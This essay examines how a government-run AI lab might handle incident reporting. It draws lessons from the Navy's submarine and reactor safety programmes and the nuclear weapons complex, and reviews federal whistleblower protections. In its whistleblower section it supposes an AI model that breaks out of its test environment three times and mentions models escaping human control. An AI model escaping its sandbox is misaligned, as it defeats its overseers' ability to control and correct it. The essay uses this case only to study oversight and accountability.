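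These proposals deal mainly with what companies tell the government. But a company can report only what it knows, and it often relies on an employee to speak up first. Limiting the company's liability would not protect an engineer who expects her manager to blame her. This is why the aviation system protects the pilot. According to an essay for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the organisations best able to understand these failures are also the most reluctant to document them.

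### Who would receive reports from a state lab?

A government that runs its own AI lab would sometimes report to itself. If the lab belonged to the Pentagon and Michael's office received the reports, the same department would be responsible for any accident and for deciding how serious it was. The FAA has a similar conflict, because it both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. In 2004 it set up an internal office to oversee the safety of its air traffic branch, but Route 4 stayed open for another 20 years.

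Bills about private companies most often choose the Commerce Department to receive reports. Both the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in June, and the draft that Anthropic has shared with Congress would do this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluators to tell the department about certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. Commerce would be more detached from a Pentagon lab than the Pentagon is, but its secretary also works for the president, who might not want to hear that his project had a problem.

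*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems run by a regulator with those run by another agency. NASA's experience suggests that another agency is better for reports from individuals. Although NASA is part of the government, pilots have trusted it with their mistakes for half a century because it can't punish them and doesn't give their names to anyone who can. A state lab could use a similar body whose staff had security clearances. NASA's alerts don't oblige anyone to respond, so that body would need some way to make the lab do so.

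An independent investigator like the NTSB could examine the serious cases. The NTSB criticised both the FAA and the Army in public, which an office inside either one would have found difficult. But it can only recommend changes, and President Trump's removal of one of its members in 2025 showed that its independence has limits. Congressional committees with access to secrets could also receive reports, but they have few technical staff and might leak a report to embarrass the other party.

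Removing names from reports would also protect people less in a state lab than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of American pilots could have written an anonymous report about a confusing runway. If an AI agent misbehaves in a secret experiment that only six people know about, their manager can probably guess who reported it.

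## Which government programmes have handled dangerous technology well?

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme has collected reports of small mistakes since the 1950s from staff whose work is largely secret, and by its own account it has never had a reactor accident. Over the same decades, the government's nuclear weapons factories leaked radioactive waste into the ground, even though both programmes handled dangerous nuclear materials, kept secrets and answered at least partly to what is now the Department of Energy.

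### Submarines after Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows exactly why, but the Navy's best guess is that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room (Sullivan 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). In this account, seawater then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the pipes that should have helped the submarine surface.

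Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect kind. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them, on condition that this did not delay the ship, and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard, but Thresher went to sea.

Two months after the accident, the Navy started a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. Its only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and bring the submarine back up if water gets in. Before a submarine can operate without restrictions, the Navy must certify the design, materials, construction and testing of every part that serves this purpose. Workers sign records of each weld and test, and a good weld without a record doesn't count. Auditors then compare a sample of the records with the equipment itself, so falsifying a record is riskier than it was at the Phoenix veterans' hospital.

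SUBSAFE also separates the people who want a submarine finished from those who decide whether it is safe. A programme manager manages cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and approves exceptions, and a safety office does the audits. All three take part when the manager asks for certification, and any of them can stop the process. At NASA, by contrast, the booster manager had waived his own launch constraint.

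The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost only Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme. This comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect, because most of the earlier losses involved primitive submarines. In the 18 years after the Second World War the Navy lost three, or one every six years. If losses had continued at that rate, the chance of losing at most one in the next 40 years would have been about 1 per cent. Better submarines and training may explain part of the improvement.

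SUBSAFE's success also made people careless. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that staff had begun to treat its standards as goals rather than requirements. The loss of Challenger made the reviewers' work more urgent. The Navy now requires yearly training in which staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The records can also be false. In 2021 Elaine Thomas, a former laboratory director at a foundry that cast steel for submarine hulls, pleaded guilty to fraud. She had falsified strength tests for three decades, partly because she thought one of the Navy's requirements was stupid. The auditors had not caught her. A colleague preparing to take over her job discovered the fraud in 2017 after noticing suspicious results.

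### The admiral who gets a copy of every letter

Hyman Rickover founded the naval reactor programme, Naval Reactors, in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. When he retired, President Reagan gave his successors eight-year terms, which Congress later wrote into law. The director must be technically qualified and holds authority in both the Navy and the Energy Department. The two departments can end a term early only if both agree, according to the text on the government archive govinfo.

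The staff stay even longer. As director, Bowman told Congress in 2003 that his section heads had spent an average of more than 25 years in the programme (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*). A junior engineer who helps design a component may be responsible for it years later, so she has more reason to worry about slow failures than an official who expects to leave in four years.

NASA studied the programme shortly after losing Columbia and described several ways for bad news to reach the director (NASA, 2003). The heads of field offices and the main contractors talk to him privately at least every two weeks, and the captains of nuclear ships write to him regularly. When an engineer at headquarters proposes a decision, she sends a letter to everyone whose work the decision would affect, copying the director. If her colleagues still disagree after discussing it, they write a dissent,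 and he hears both sides. Managers are supposed to look for objections even when nobody has raised one.

Unlike SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors does not give its safety section a veto. The section is one of about 25 with a say, because the programme expects every engineer to be responsible for safety. Both programmes succeeded with different structures, so it is hard to credit either structure with the results. But in both, a programme manager under pressure to meet a deadline can't approve an exception alone. Naval Reactors also pays its main contractors a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they earn nothing extra by finishing early.

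The programme treats minor faults as useful information. Crews and laboratories must report any departure from normal operation, explain its cause and say how they will prevent a repeat. Headquarters engineers review the reports and share them with other sites. By 1991 staff at the programme's nine land-based reactors had filed about 12,000 reports, or roughly 300 a year, many about things like blown fuses and loose wires.

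Naval Reactors does assign blame. Rickover thought that nobody was responsible for a task unless you could point to that person when it went wrong. His programme may still get honest reports because reporting is so routine. A captain who has already reported 20 minor faults reveals little about himself by reporting another, but he would look dishonest if an auditor found one he had hidden. Routine reporting doesn't always keep people honest. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating at a training reactor in South Carolina, where answers to a qualification exam had been passed around for years.

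Most accounts of the programme's safety come from the programme itself. The best outside check is GAO (1991), an investigation by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Employees had alleged that the programme's laboratories exposed people to radiation and ran unsafe reactors. The investigators invited more than 4,000 workers by letter to contact them outside working hours, and reviewed over 1,700 incident reports, but did not examine submarines at sea. They found some exposed asbestos and old waste problems, but no accident that had damaged reactor fuel and no evidence that any worker had exceeded the federal radiation limit since 1967.

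The investigators reached this favourable verdict even though Naval Reactors had historically been exempt from most outside oversight. They found no sign that it routinely classified documents to hide problems, although they thought its secrecy had made the public suspicious. The GAO witness who presented the findings to Congress said he usually came to discuss the Energy Department's problems and was pleased to discuss "a positive program in DOE", according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *GAO Testimony on ESH at NR Facilities*.

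By December 2024 the programme was running 97 reactors and had more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation, according to Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). But shutting down a reactor to protect it can endanger the ship. If the Navy is right about the submarine Thresher, the submarine's reactor shut down as designed and left the crew without the power they needed to surface. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

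### Hanford, Rocky Flats and Los Alamos

Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium for the Manhattan Project and then for most of the Cold War. It left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked. In December 1949, its operators deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside in a secret experiment. The public learned of the release in 1986, when it was far too late for most of those responsible to lose their jobs over it.

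The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, shaped plutonium into the cores of nuclear weapons. Fires in 1957 and 1969 released plutonium, and waste contaminated the soil. The Energy Department had paid Rockwell, the contractor, performance bonuses before the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant in June 1989. It was unusual for one part of the government to raid another. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine.

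The Energy Department was slow to check its own factories. In *Nuclear Safety* (1986), GAO told it to finish reviewing the safety of its high-hazard weapons facilities, some of which had run for decades. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush appointed James Watkins, a retired admiral who had trained under Rickover, as energy secretary. Watkins could not quickly make the weapons complex work like Naval Reactors. He tied more of the contractors' bonuses to safety and the environment and sent in inspectors known as Tiger Teams, but the title of a March 1993 GAO report, listed by LegiStorm, describes the repairs as "Progressing Slower Than Planned".

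### An outside board with one member

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because it was worried about conditions at the weapons sites. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) describes the board's job as giving independent advice to the energy secretary, who both operates and regulates the sites. The Energy Department can reject the board's recommendations but has to respond publicly, so ignoring a warning could at least embarrass the department.

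Events at Los Alamos show how slowly this can work. In 2011, technicians in the laboratory's plutonium building, PF-4, placed eight rods of plutonium side by side to take a photograph. Enough plutonium close together can start a chain reaction and give everyone nearby a fatal dose of radiation. A supervisor noticed in time. The board's staff had criticised the laboratory's precautions against such accidents, and many of the specialists responsible for those precautions had left. In June 2013, the laboratory's director paused most of the work in the building, and some of it did not restart for more than three years.

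The pause was costly and embarrassing, so it is evidence that a government laboratory can stop dangerous work even when it has weapons to maintain. But it came almost two years after the photograph, so the near miss alone had not been enough to stop the work.

The board has since lost most of its members. It should have five and needs three to take formal decisions, but it has had fewer than three since January 2025, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that the acting chairman's term ended in October 2025, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. The same month, The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless the administration filled the seats. DNFSB's *Press Releases* listed no new member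 as of late April 2026.

The board's staff have kept working, and in 2026 they told a conference that an earthquake might set off an experiment in an underground nuclear weapons laboratory in Nevada. People had known about faults in the rock there since at least 1989, and the board had written to the energy secretary about them in 2024. The department answered that it planned to investigate, but the staff said it had taken no substantive action, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab*.

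The department is losing its own people too. Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* reports that Hanford's federal workforce fell from 305 to 209 in the 2025 fiscal year. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons lost nearly 12 per cent of its federal staff while its workload reached its highest level since the Cold War, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*. These cuts leave fewer people to notice the small problems that Naval Reactors works hard to collect, though they don't prove that an accident is coming.

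### Is high reliability real?

Scholars disagree about how much to infer from organisations that rarely fail. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that in the mid-1980s a group at Berkeley began studying hazardous work that usually went well. The group watched air traffic controllers, the operators of an electricity grid and the crews of nuclear aircraft carriers. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini argued in 1991 that such organisations failed much less often than existing theories predicted. People in them followed the chain of command in quiet periods but deferred to whoever knew most when under pressure. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck could stop a landing.

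Carriers also provide evidence that long service is not essential everywhere. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that carriers performed very well with young crews, even though half of the officers left each year. But carrier crews launch and land aircraft repeatedly, so newcomers quickly get a lot of practice, while the designer of a new reactor may wait years to discover a mistake.

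The political scientist Scott Sagan was less optimistic. In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, he used declassified documents and interviews to examine how the American military had handled nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, although the military had looked extraordinarily reliable because it had avoided an accidental nuclear explosion and an accidental war.

Simulated attack data contributed to false alarms in the US military twice in 17 years. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey were running a tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite appeared. They reported that a missile was heading for Florida. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the main warning system and showed a huge Soviet attack.

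Sagan also thought that commanders protected their own interests. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Spain, and its four hydrogen bombs fell on and near the village of Palomares. The Air Force valued the flights that kept armed bombers in the air and resisted ending them. The flights continued on a smaller scale until another armed bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968.

A defender of high reliability could answer that someone caught each false alarm in time, but Sagan thought luck had helped. The two sides relied on different kinds of evidence because the Berkeley group could watch thousands of landings, while Sagan was studying an event that had never happened and had to look at near misses.

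A clean record is much stronger evidence of safety when there have been many chances to fail. Suppose an accident has the same chance *p* each year. The chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5 per cent only if *p* is more than about 3/*n*. Naval Reactors has gone 7,600 reactor-years without an accident, so its risk is unlikely to be higher than about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years. When Sagan's book came out, there had been 48 years without an accidental nuclear war, which was enough to rule out only risks above about 6 per cent a year.

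Both sides thought that organisations handling dangerous technology could not be perfectly safe, but that leaders who cared about safety could reduce accidents. They disagreed mainly about how well organisations learn and whether backup systems make accidents less likely or create new ways to fail. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both sides and insist that reliability is different from safety. A machine can do exactly what its designers specified every time and still hurt people if the specification was wrong. This distinction matters for AI because an obedient model might reliably carry out a dangerous instruction.

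### Why the results differed

The submarine programmes and the weapons complex differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate a cause, though it can rule out some simple explanations.

| Possible explanation | Submarine programmes | Weapons complex |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Heavy | Heavy |
| Outside checks before 1988 | Few on naval reactors | Few |
| Pressure to produce | Strong, but fixed fees for the main reactor contractors | Strong, with bonuses for contractors |
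| Time before harm became obvious | Often minutes | Often decades |
| People most at risk | Crews | Workers and neighbours |

Secrecy and the lack of outside checks can't explain the difference by themselves, because Naval Reactors was secretive and largely policed itself. Understanding the technology well isn't enough to make a programme safe. Hanford's engineers knew the waste was dangerous. The Soviet navy used the same reactor physics as the American one, but in 1961 a cooling failure on its submarine K-19 exposed the crew to lethal radiation.

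How quickly harm became obvious seems more important. Nobody can hide a sunken submarine for long, and the Navy knows who built it. Many of its designers and senior managers also go to sea on a submarine's first trials, so their own lives depend on its joints. At Hanford, a manager could meet his plutonium target this year and leave a leaking tank to his successors. This fits the earlier argument that fear of blame works best against a disaster that is sudden, visible and easy to trace.

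Pressure to produce also mattered, though the Navy was racing the Soviet Union too. The inspectors who were not allowed to delay Thresher faced the same sort of pressure as Hanford's managers. After 1963, someone who was not responsible for the production schedule could stop the Navy's work. The weapons complex got an outside board 25 years later, but it could only advise. Outside checks probably matter most where harm is slow, because the people in charge have less to fear from it.

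### Would a state AI lab be more like Naval Reactors or Hanford?

Physicists had been running reactors for 12 years when the first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. They could measure how fast a chain reaction grew and calculate what would happen if a pump failed. Rickover's team had built a full-size version of the submarine's reactor on land. The reactor partly regulated itself, because its cooling water became less dense as it heated up, which slowed the reaction.

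AI researchers can't calculate how more training will change a large model's behaviour, and a test shows only what the model did in that test. Nobody can yet inspect an advanced model as they would a weld and certify that it will follow its makers' intentions. The methods of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, would suit narrower questions, such as whether a test computer is connected to the internet or who can copy the model's weights.

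Naval engineers also had time to learn from small problems. In its first 55 years, Naval Reactors developed 27 plant designs and installed them in 210 ships, so a report about a faulty valve could help dozens of crews for decades. An AI lab that replaces its best model every few months would have less time to use each lesson, though some faults would carry over to the next model.

Rickover was willing to give up a promising technology as well. The submarine Seawolf first had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which is more efficient than water in some ways but burns on contact with it. After leaks and other trouble, the Navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. The director of a state AI lab might find it much harder to drop a powerful but unpredictable training method if she thought China was using it.

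Congress could pass a law giving the lab's leaders similarly long terms. Keeping engineers for 25 years would be harder, because AI companies can offer them far more money. The lab's staff would also face a less immediate danger than that of diving in a new submarine, although a catastrophe might kill them along with everyone else.

The lab's purpose might also resemble Hanford's more than SUBSAFE's. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department has recently changed safety rules to get at least three experimental commercial reactors built by 4 July 2026. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that the department had cut more than 750 pages of requirements without publishing the new versions. The department said the changes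 would not jeopardise safety, and some of the cut pages may have been useless. But before the public could see the new rules, the department had shared them with the companies it was supposed to regulate.

A state AI lab would probably take a long time to show which kind of programme it was. By the same arithmetic as before, five years without a catastrophe would not rule out a 45 per cent annual risk of one. Its supporters could cite a perfect record long before it was good evidence that the lab was safe.

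## What happens to federal employees who report danger?

Confidential reporting works best when people describe their own small mistakes. An engineer who reports that her manager is hiding a danger needs another kind of protection, because he can often guess who reported him. She is a whistleblower, an employee who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. American law lets whistleblowers challenge punishment by their employers, but how they can do so depends heavily on who the employer is.

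Suppose an AI model in a government lab has broken out of its test environment three times. A safety engineer discovers that her manager signed a form saying the lab had fixed the fault, although nobody had. She tells the lab's director, and two months later her manager takes her off the project. The table shows where she could turn for help, depending on which of four jobs she holds.

| Her job | Main protection | Who investigates the retaliation | Who decides |
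|---|---|---|---|
| Career civil servant | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, strengthened in 2012 | Office of Special Counsel (OSC) | Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), then a federal appeals court |
| Civil servant in an at-will policy post | Her agency's own policy, under a rule of February 2026 | Her agency | Her agency |
| Contractor's employee at a national laboratory | A 2013 law on federal contractors | The Energy Department's inspector general | The department, or a jury if she goes to court |
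| Intelligence employee | A 2012 presidential directive and a 2014 law | Her agency's inspector general | The head of her agency |

### If she is a career civil servant

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 made it illegal for managers to punish most federal employees for whistleblowing. It created the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) to investigate retaliation and the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) to rule on it. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 separated OSC from the MSPB and let employees bring their own retaliation cases if OSC did not act for them.

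Judges then narrowed the law. They decided, for example, that it did not protect an employee who reported a danger to the person responsible for it, or who reported one as part of her normal duties. Those exceptions would have left many safety engineers unprotected. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 overturned them, although people whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing still have to prove more than others do. An engineer who tests models probably wouldn't have to meet that higher standard, but one who audits the lab's compliance with its rules might.

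The engineer is protected only if she reasonably believes that her information shows a broken law or rule, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". She doesn't have to be right. The 2012 law added some kinds of scientific censorship to this list. If the lab's rules required the form to be honest, her report that it was false should qualify.

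A warning about the model is a harder case, because judges ask how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. They developed this test in the case of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who told the Washington Post in 2003 that her force had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. The Interior Department fired her the next year, and the MSPB did not order it to take her back until 2011. An AI engineer who warned that models might one day escape human control would probably fail the test. She would have a better chance if she reported that the model had escaped three times through a gap that was still open.

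The law also doesn't normally protect someone who merely disagrees with a lawful policy. If the director decided to train a larger model despite the risk, the engineer could object, but her objection might not count as whistleblowing. Many of the most important disagreements in an AI lab would be like this.

Secrecy limits whom the engineer can tell. If her information is not secret, the law can protect her even when she gives it to a journalist. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some flights. The government argued that its own regulations made the plan secret, but the court held that only an act of Congress or an executive order could remove his protection. Such an order covers classified information. The engineer could take classified information to OSC, an inspector general or an official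 her agency had chosen to receive it, and in some circumstances to Congress. If she took it to a newspaper, she would lose her protection and might go to prison.

She can also ask the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) to act on the danger itself. OSC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification and Performance Budget Goals* describes the process. OSC has 45 days to decide whether there is a substantial likelihood that she is right. If it thinks so, it refers her disclosure to the head of her agency, who has to investigate and report back. She may comment on the agency's report before OSC sends it to the president and Congress.

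The agency in charge of a state lab would therefore investigate its own lab. However, agencies do sometimes confirm their own failings. Employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration told OSC that their agency had listed active mines in US Pacific territories as "abandoned", which let it skip compulsory inspections. The agency's investigation confirmed this, and its parent department's inspector general published an urgent warning about miners' safety. The false form in the imaginary lab is a similar kind of wrongdoing, and paper records would help to prove it. An agency could more easily dispute an engineer's judgement that a model was dangerous.

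### How she would prove retaliation

The engineer normally has to complain to OSC first, and she can take her own case to the MSPB only after OSC closes her case or 120 days pass without a result. If the lab fires her, she can usually appeal directly to the MSPB. She has to tell OSC about every disclosure she will later rely on. A doctor at a veterans' hospital lost her case in 2025 partly because she had left the relevant disclosures out of her OSC complaint, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026).

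She must then show that she made a protected disclosure. One complaint by an Army employee named Sadler failed at this step because a court found his allegations too vague. The engineer should therefore give the dates of the three escapes and describe the false form, rather than complain about a "reckless culture".

Next, she has to show that her employer took action against her, such as firing her, giving her a poor rating or greatly changing her duties. Taking her off the project would probably count if it left her with very different work. She also has to prove that her disclosure contributed to the action. Showing that her manager knew about the disclosure and moved her two months later is usually enough.

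The agency must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. This is a much higher standard than "more likely than not." Judges consider how good the agency's reasons were, how strong a motive its officials had to retaliate, and how it treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle.

Agencies often meet this standard. In *Biswas v. Department of Veterans Affairs*, another 2025 case, an appeals court held that the MSPB had wrongly treated a doctor's emails to the head of her department as insubordination. She still lost, because the department's other evidence convinced the judges that it would have ended her appointment anyway. In Sadler's second complaint, the Army won partly because officials had discussed disciplining him before he made it. A whistleblower with an imperfect record is therefore in a weak position, and an engineer who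 has argued with her manager for months may well have such a record.

Sadler also wanted the MSPB to penalise the Army for destroying relevant records. The board declined because the Army had destroyed them as a normal business practice and he could not show that it had meant to keep them from him. If a state lab routinely deleted its test logs after 90 days, the engineer could lose her best evidence in the same way.

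The regional offices of the Merit Systems Protection Board decided 512 of these individual whistleblower appeals in the fiscal year ending September 2025. They dismissed 330, or 64 per cent, and the two sides settled 88. Judges ruled on the merits of only 94. The board doesn't report how many whistleblowers won. Appeals can be dismissed because of a missed deadline or a withdrawal, so a dismissal doesn't mean that nobody retaliated. But an engineer deciding whether to speak up would see that fewer than one appeal in five produced a ruling on what had happened.

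### If her job becomes a policy post

In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, finalized a rule creating a job category called Schedule Policy/Career for career employees whose work influences policy. Employees in this category become at-will workers, so their agency can dismiss them without the usual procedures or a right of appeal. The office estimated that about 50,000 positions would move into the category. A position moves only after the president orders it, and opponents have challenged the rule in court.

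The 1978 law never covered jobs that the government had set apart because they involve making policy, so the rule removes these employees from the whistleblower system. They could not take a retaliation case to OSC or the MSPB. Instead, the rule requires each agency to write its own policy against retaliation.

A safety engineer who only ran tests might fall outside the category. One who drafted the lab's rules for releasing models, or advised the director on whether to pause training, could more easily fall into it. Warnings from people in those roles would matter most, because they would know both what the tests had found and what the director planned to do about it.

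The government's personnel office wrote that most of the employees concerned would "retain protections against prohibited personnel practices including retaliation against whistleblowing". Supporters also argue that voters choose a president to carry out a programme, and that officials who help make policy should not be able to obstruct it while holding jobs they can hardly lose. This is a serious argument, because it would be hard to claim that an engineer was protecting the public if she simply refused to help with a project that Congress had approved and the president wanted.

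Critics reply that the protections do little if the accused agency enforces them. *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, calls them "merely symbolic" without an independent judge. POGO wants Congress to let these employees go straight to federal court and ask for a jury. It also suspects the estimate of 50,000 is too low, because the government has widened the criteria and the head of the personnel office can ask the president to add more jobs. About 94 per cent of some 40,500 public comments opposed the rule, although commenters are not representative of the public.

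Both descriptions can be accurate. The engineer would still have a written promise against retaliation by her manager, and a conscientious agency might keep it. But if it didn't, she would have nowhere outside the agency to go. The Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members were both Republicans when it published its report, accepted that the change would remove these employees' statutory whistleblower protections. It also warned that people might come to believe the government was dismissing employees for their opinions. Fear of being dismissed could keep an engineer quiet even if nobody in her lab ever lost a job that way.

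### If she works for a contractor

At a laboratory like Los Alamos, the engineer would work for a contractor, so OSC could not pursue her retaliation case. Under the 2013 law, which Congress made permanent in 2016, she would have three years to complain to the Energy Department's inspector general. The law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as well as reports of serious misconduct connected with a federal contract. She could report to Congress, an inspector general or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. After receiving the inspector general's report, the department would decide whether to order a remedy. If it refused, or if 210 days passed without a decision, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

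This protection is in some respects better than a civil servant's, because the MSPB has no juries. But it does not cover a contractor's employee who goes to a newspaper, and it excludes contractors working for intelligence agencies. The Energy Department has a separate complaints programme for its contractors' employees, with a deadline of only 90 days.

Nuclear workers have an older law, the Energy Reorganization Act, which lets them complain to the Labor Department and take the case to federal court if the department has not decided within a year. It covers nuclear safety, so it would not help someone worried about an AI model. Congress also left out contractors who work for Naval Reactors, the submarine programme with the excellent safety record. That programme may have stayed safe without this protection because its engineers had many ordinary ways to disagree.

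Walter Tamosaitis used the Energy Reorganization Act after a dispute at Hanford, the former plutonium site in Washington state. The Energy Department was paying Bechtel to build a plant there that would turn radioactive tank waste into glass. Tamosaitis managed research for the project at URS, Bechtel's main subcontractor. He worried that the plant's mixers would not keep the waste moving. Solids could then settle at the bottom of the tanks and trap flammable hydrogen or, in the worst case, bring enough plutonium together to start a chain reaction.

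Bechtel stood to earn a fee of several million dollars if it settled the mixing question by the end of June 2010, and it declared the question settled. On 1 July, Tamosaitis brought a list of about 50 unresolved concerns to a meeting. Bechtel's project director complained to a URS manager by email that Tamosaitis was "killing us", and the manager replied that Tamosaitis would be gone the next day. On 2 July, URS took him off the project. It later gave him a basement office and very little to do. The companies denied that they had punished him for raising concerns.

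Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the energy secretary from outside the department. The board investigated and concluded in June 2011 that the project's safety culture was flawed and discouraged technical dissent. In 2012 the Energy Department halted construction on parts of the plant while engineers worked on unresolved technical problems, including mixing.

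His own case took much longer. He complained to the Labor Department, waited a year without a decision and went to federal court in 2011. A judge ruled against him. URS laid him off in 2013, after 44 years with the company and its predecessors. In 2014 an appeals court revived his claim against URS and held that he had a right to a jury trial. The case ended before trial in August 2015, when the company that had bought URS paid him $4.1 million to settle without admitting wrongdoing.

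The settlement came more than five years after he lost his job on the project. A younger engineer with a mortgage might not be able to wait that long, and colleagues who saw him in the basement in 2010 could not know that he would receive $4.1 million. This case can't show how Hanford treated most people who raised concerns, but it does show that hiring a private contractor does not remove the pressure on a government programme, because the government's contract set both the fee and the deadline.

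A bipartisan bill to close gaps in whistleblower protections for contractors passed the Senate and won unanimous approval from a House committee, according to POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*. If the House does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

### If she works for an intelligence agency

The ordinary whistleblower laws exclude employees of the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies. In 1998 Congress gave these employees a way to report an "urgent concern" to Congress but did not protect them from retaliation for using it. President Obama prohibited retaliation in a directive of October 2012, and Congress wrote similar rules into law in 2014.

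These rules protect an engineer who reports lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a danger to public safety, but only if she tells the right people, such as her superiors, an inspector general or, if she follows the procedure, the congressional intelligence committees. An inspector general investigates any retaliation, and the head of her agency decides what to do. If she is dissatisfied, she can ask three inspectors general from other agencies to review her case, but they can only recommend a remedy, and she cannot take the case to court.

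Getting a warning to Congress can also be difficult. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether an urgent concern is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to forward it. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent. Justice Department lawyers decided it did not qualify as an urgent concern because the call was not an intelligence activity. The complaint reached Congress only after a public fight. Lawyers could make a similar argument about a flaw in an AI model that an intelligence agency had built but not yet used.

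More recently, people accused Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, of keeping a whistleblower's complaint from Congress for several months. She denied interfering. According to POGO, the affair exposed a serious flaw in the 1998 law, which relies on officials to pass on complaints that may be about them. The group also criticises new Pentagon standards that penalise "frivolous" complaints to inspectors general and ban anonymous ones. If the Pentagon ran the lab, they could deter an engineer who was only fairly sure of what she had seen.

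The Justice Department runs a separate system for FBI employees, although in 2022 Congress gave them a right to appeal to the MSPB. The department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which has a full-time staff of 18, received 50 new complaints of retaliation against FBI whistleblowers in the 2026 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%*. The same staff also had to deal with more than 2,000 complaints about the department's lawyers.

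### When the lab takes away her security clearance

A secret state lab would probably require almost all its technical staff to hold security clearances. Even if a civil servant there was well protected from being fired for what she said, her managers could have her clearance suspended and then fire her because she no longer had one.

The Supreme Court made the denial of a security clearance hard to challenge in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan had worked as a labourer at a submarine base. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. The court ruled that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the right procedure, but not whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance, because Congress had left such judgements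 about national security to the executive branch.

Egan was not a whistleblower, but lower courts have applied the ruling to people who were. If the engineer tells the MSPB that her agency revoked her clearance as revenge, the board cannot examine the reason. The 2014 law forbids such revenge, but she has to appeal within her own agency and then to a panel of inspectors general, which can't order the agency to restore the clearance. The agency also has to prove less than it would in an ordinary case. It needs to show only that it would more likely than not have revoked the clearance anyway, and the reviewers must defer to its view of the threat.

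The need for secrecy doesn't justify leaving the final decision about a whistleblower's clearance to the agency they embarrassed. Some people who report wrongdoing may also be security risks, and a judge who restored the wrong clearance could expose the lab's models to theft. The government might also have to reveal secrets to explain its decision. But an outside panel with cleared staff and the power to order a remedy could handle much of the risk.

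OSC can still negotiate. Its annual report describes a chief financial officer who complained to her agency's leaders, its inspector general and Congress. She alleged that the leaders then suspended her clearance, put her on leave and fired her. The agency settled for $600,000. An engineer at an AI lab might get a similar settlement, but the money would not restore her access to the model.

### How often does retaliation happen?

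The best evidence on how often federal employees suffer reprisals for reporting comes from the MSPB's surveys. About 18 per cent of respondents in 1992 and 11 per cent in 2010 said that, in the previous 12 months, they had personally observed or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency. Among those who reported the activity and believed they had been identified as the source, about a third in each survey said they had suffered reprisals or threats of them.

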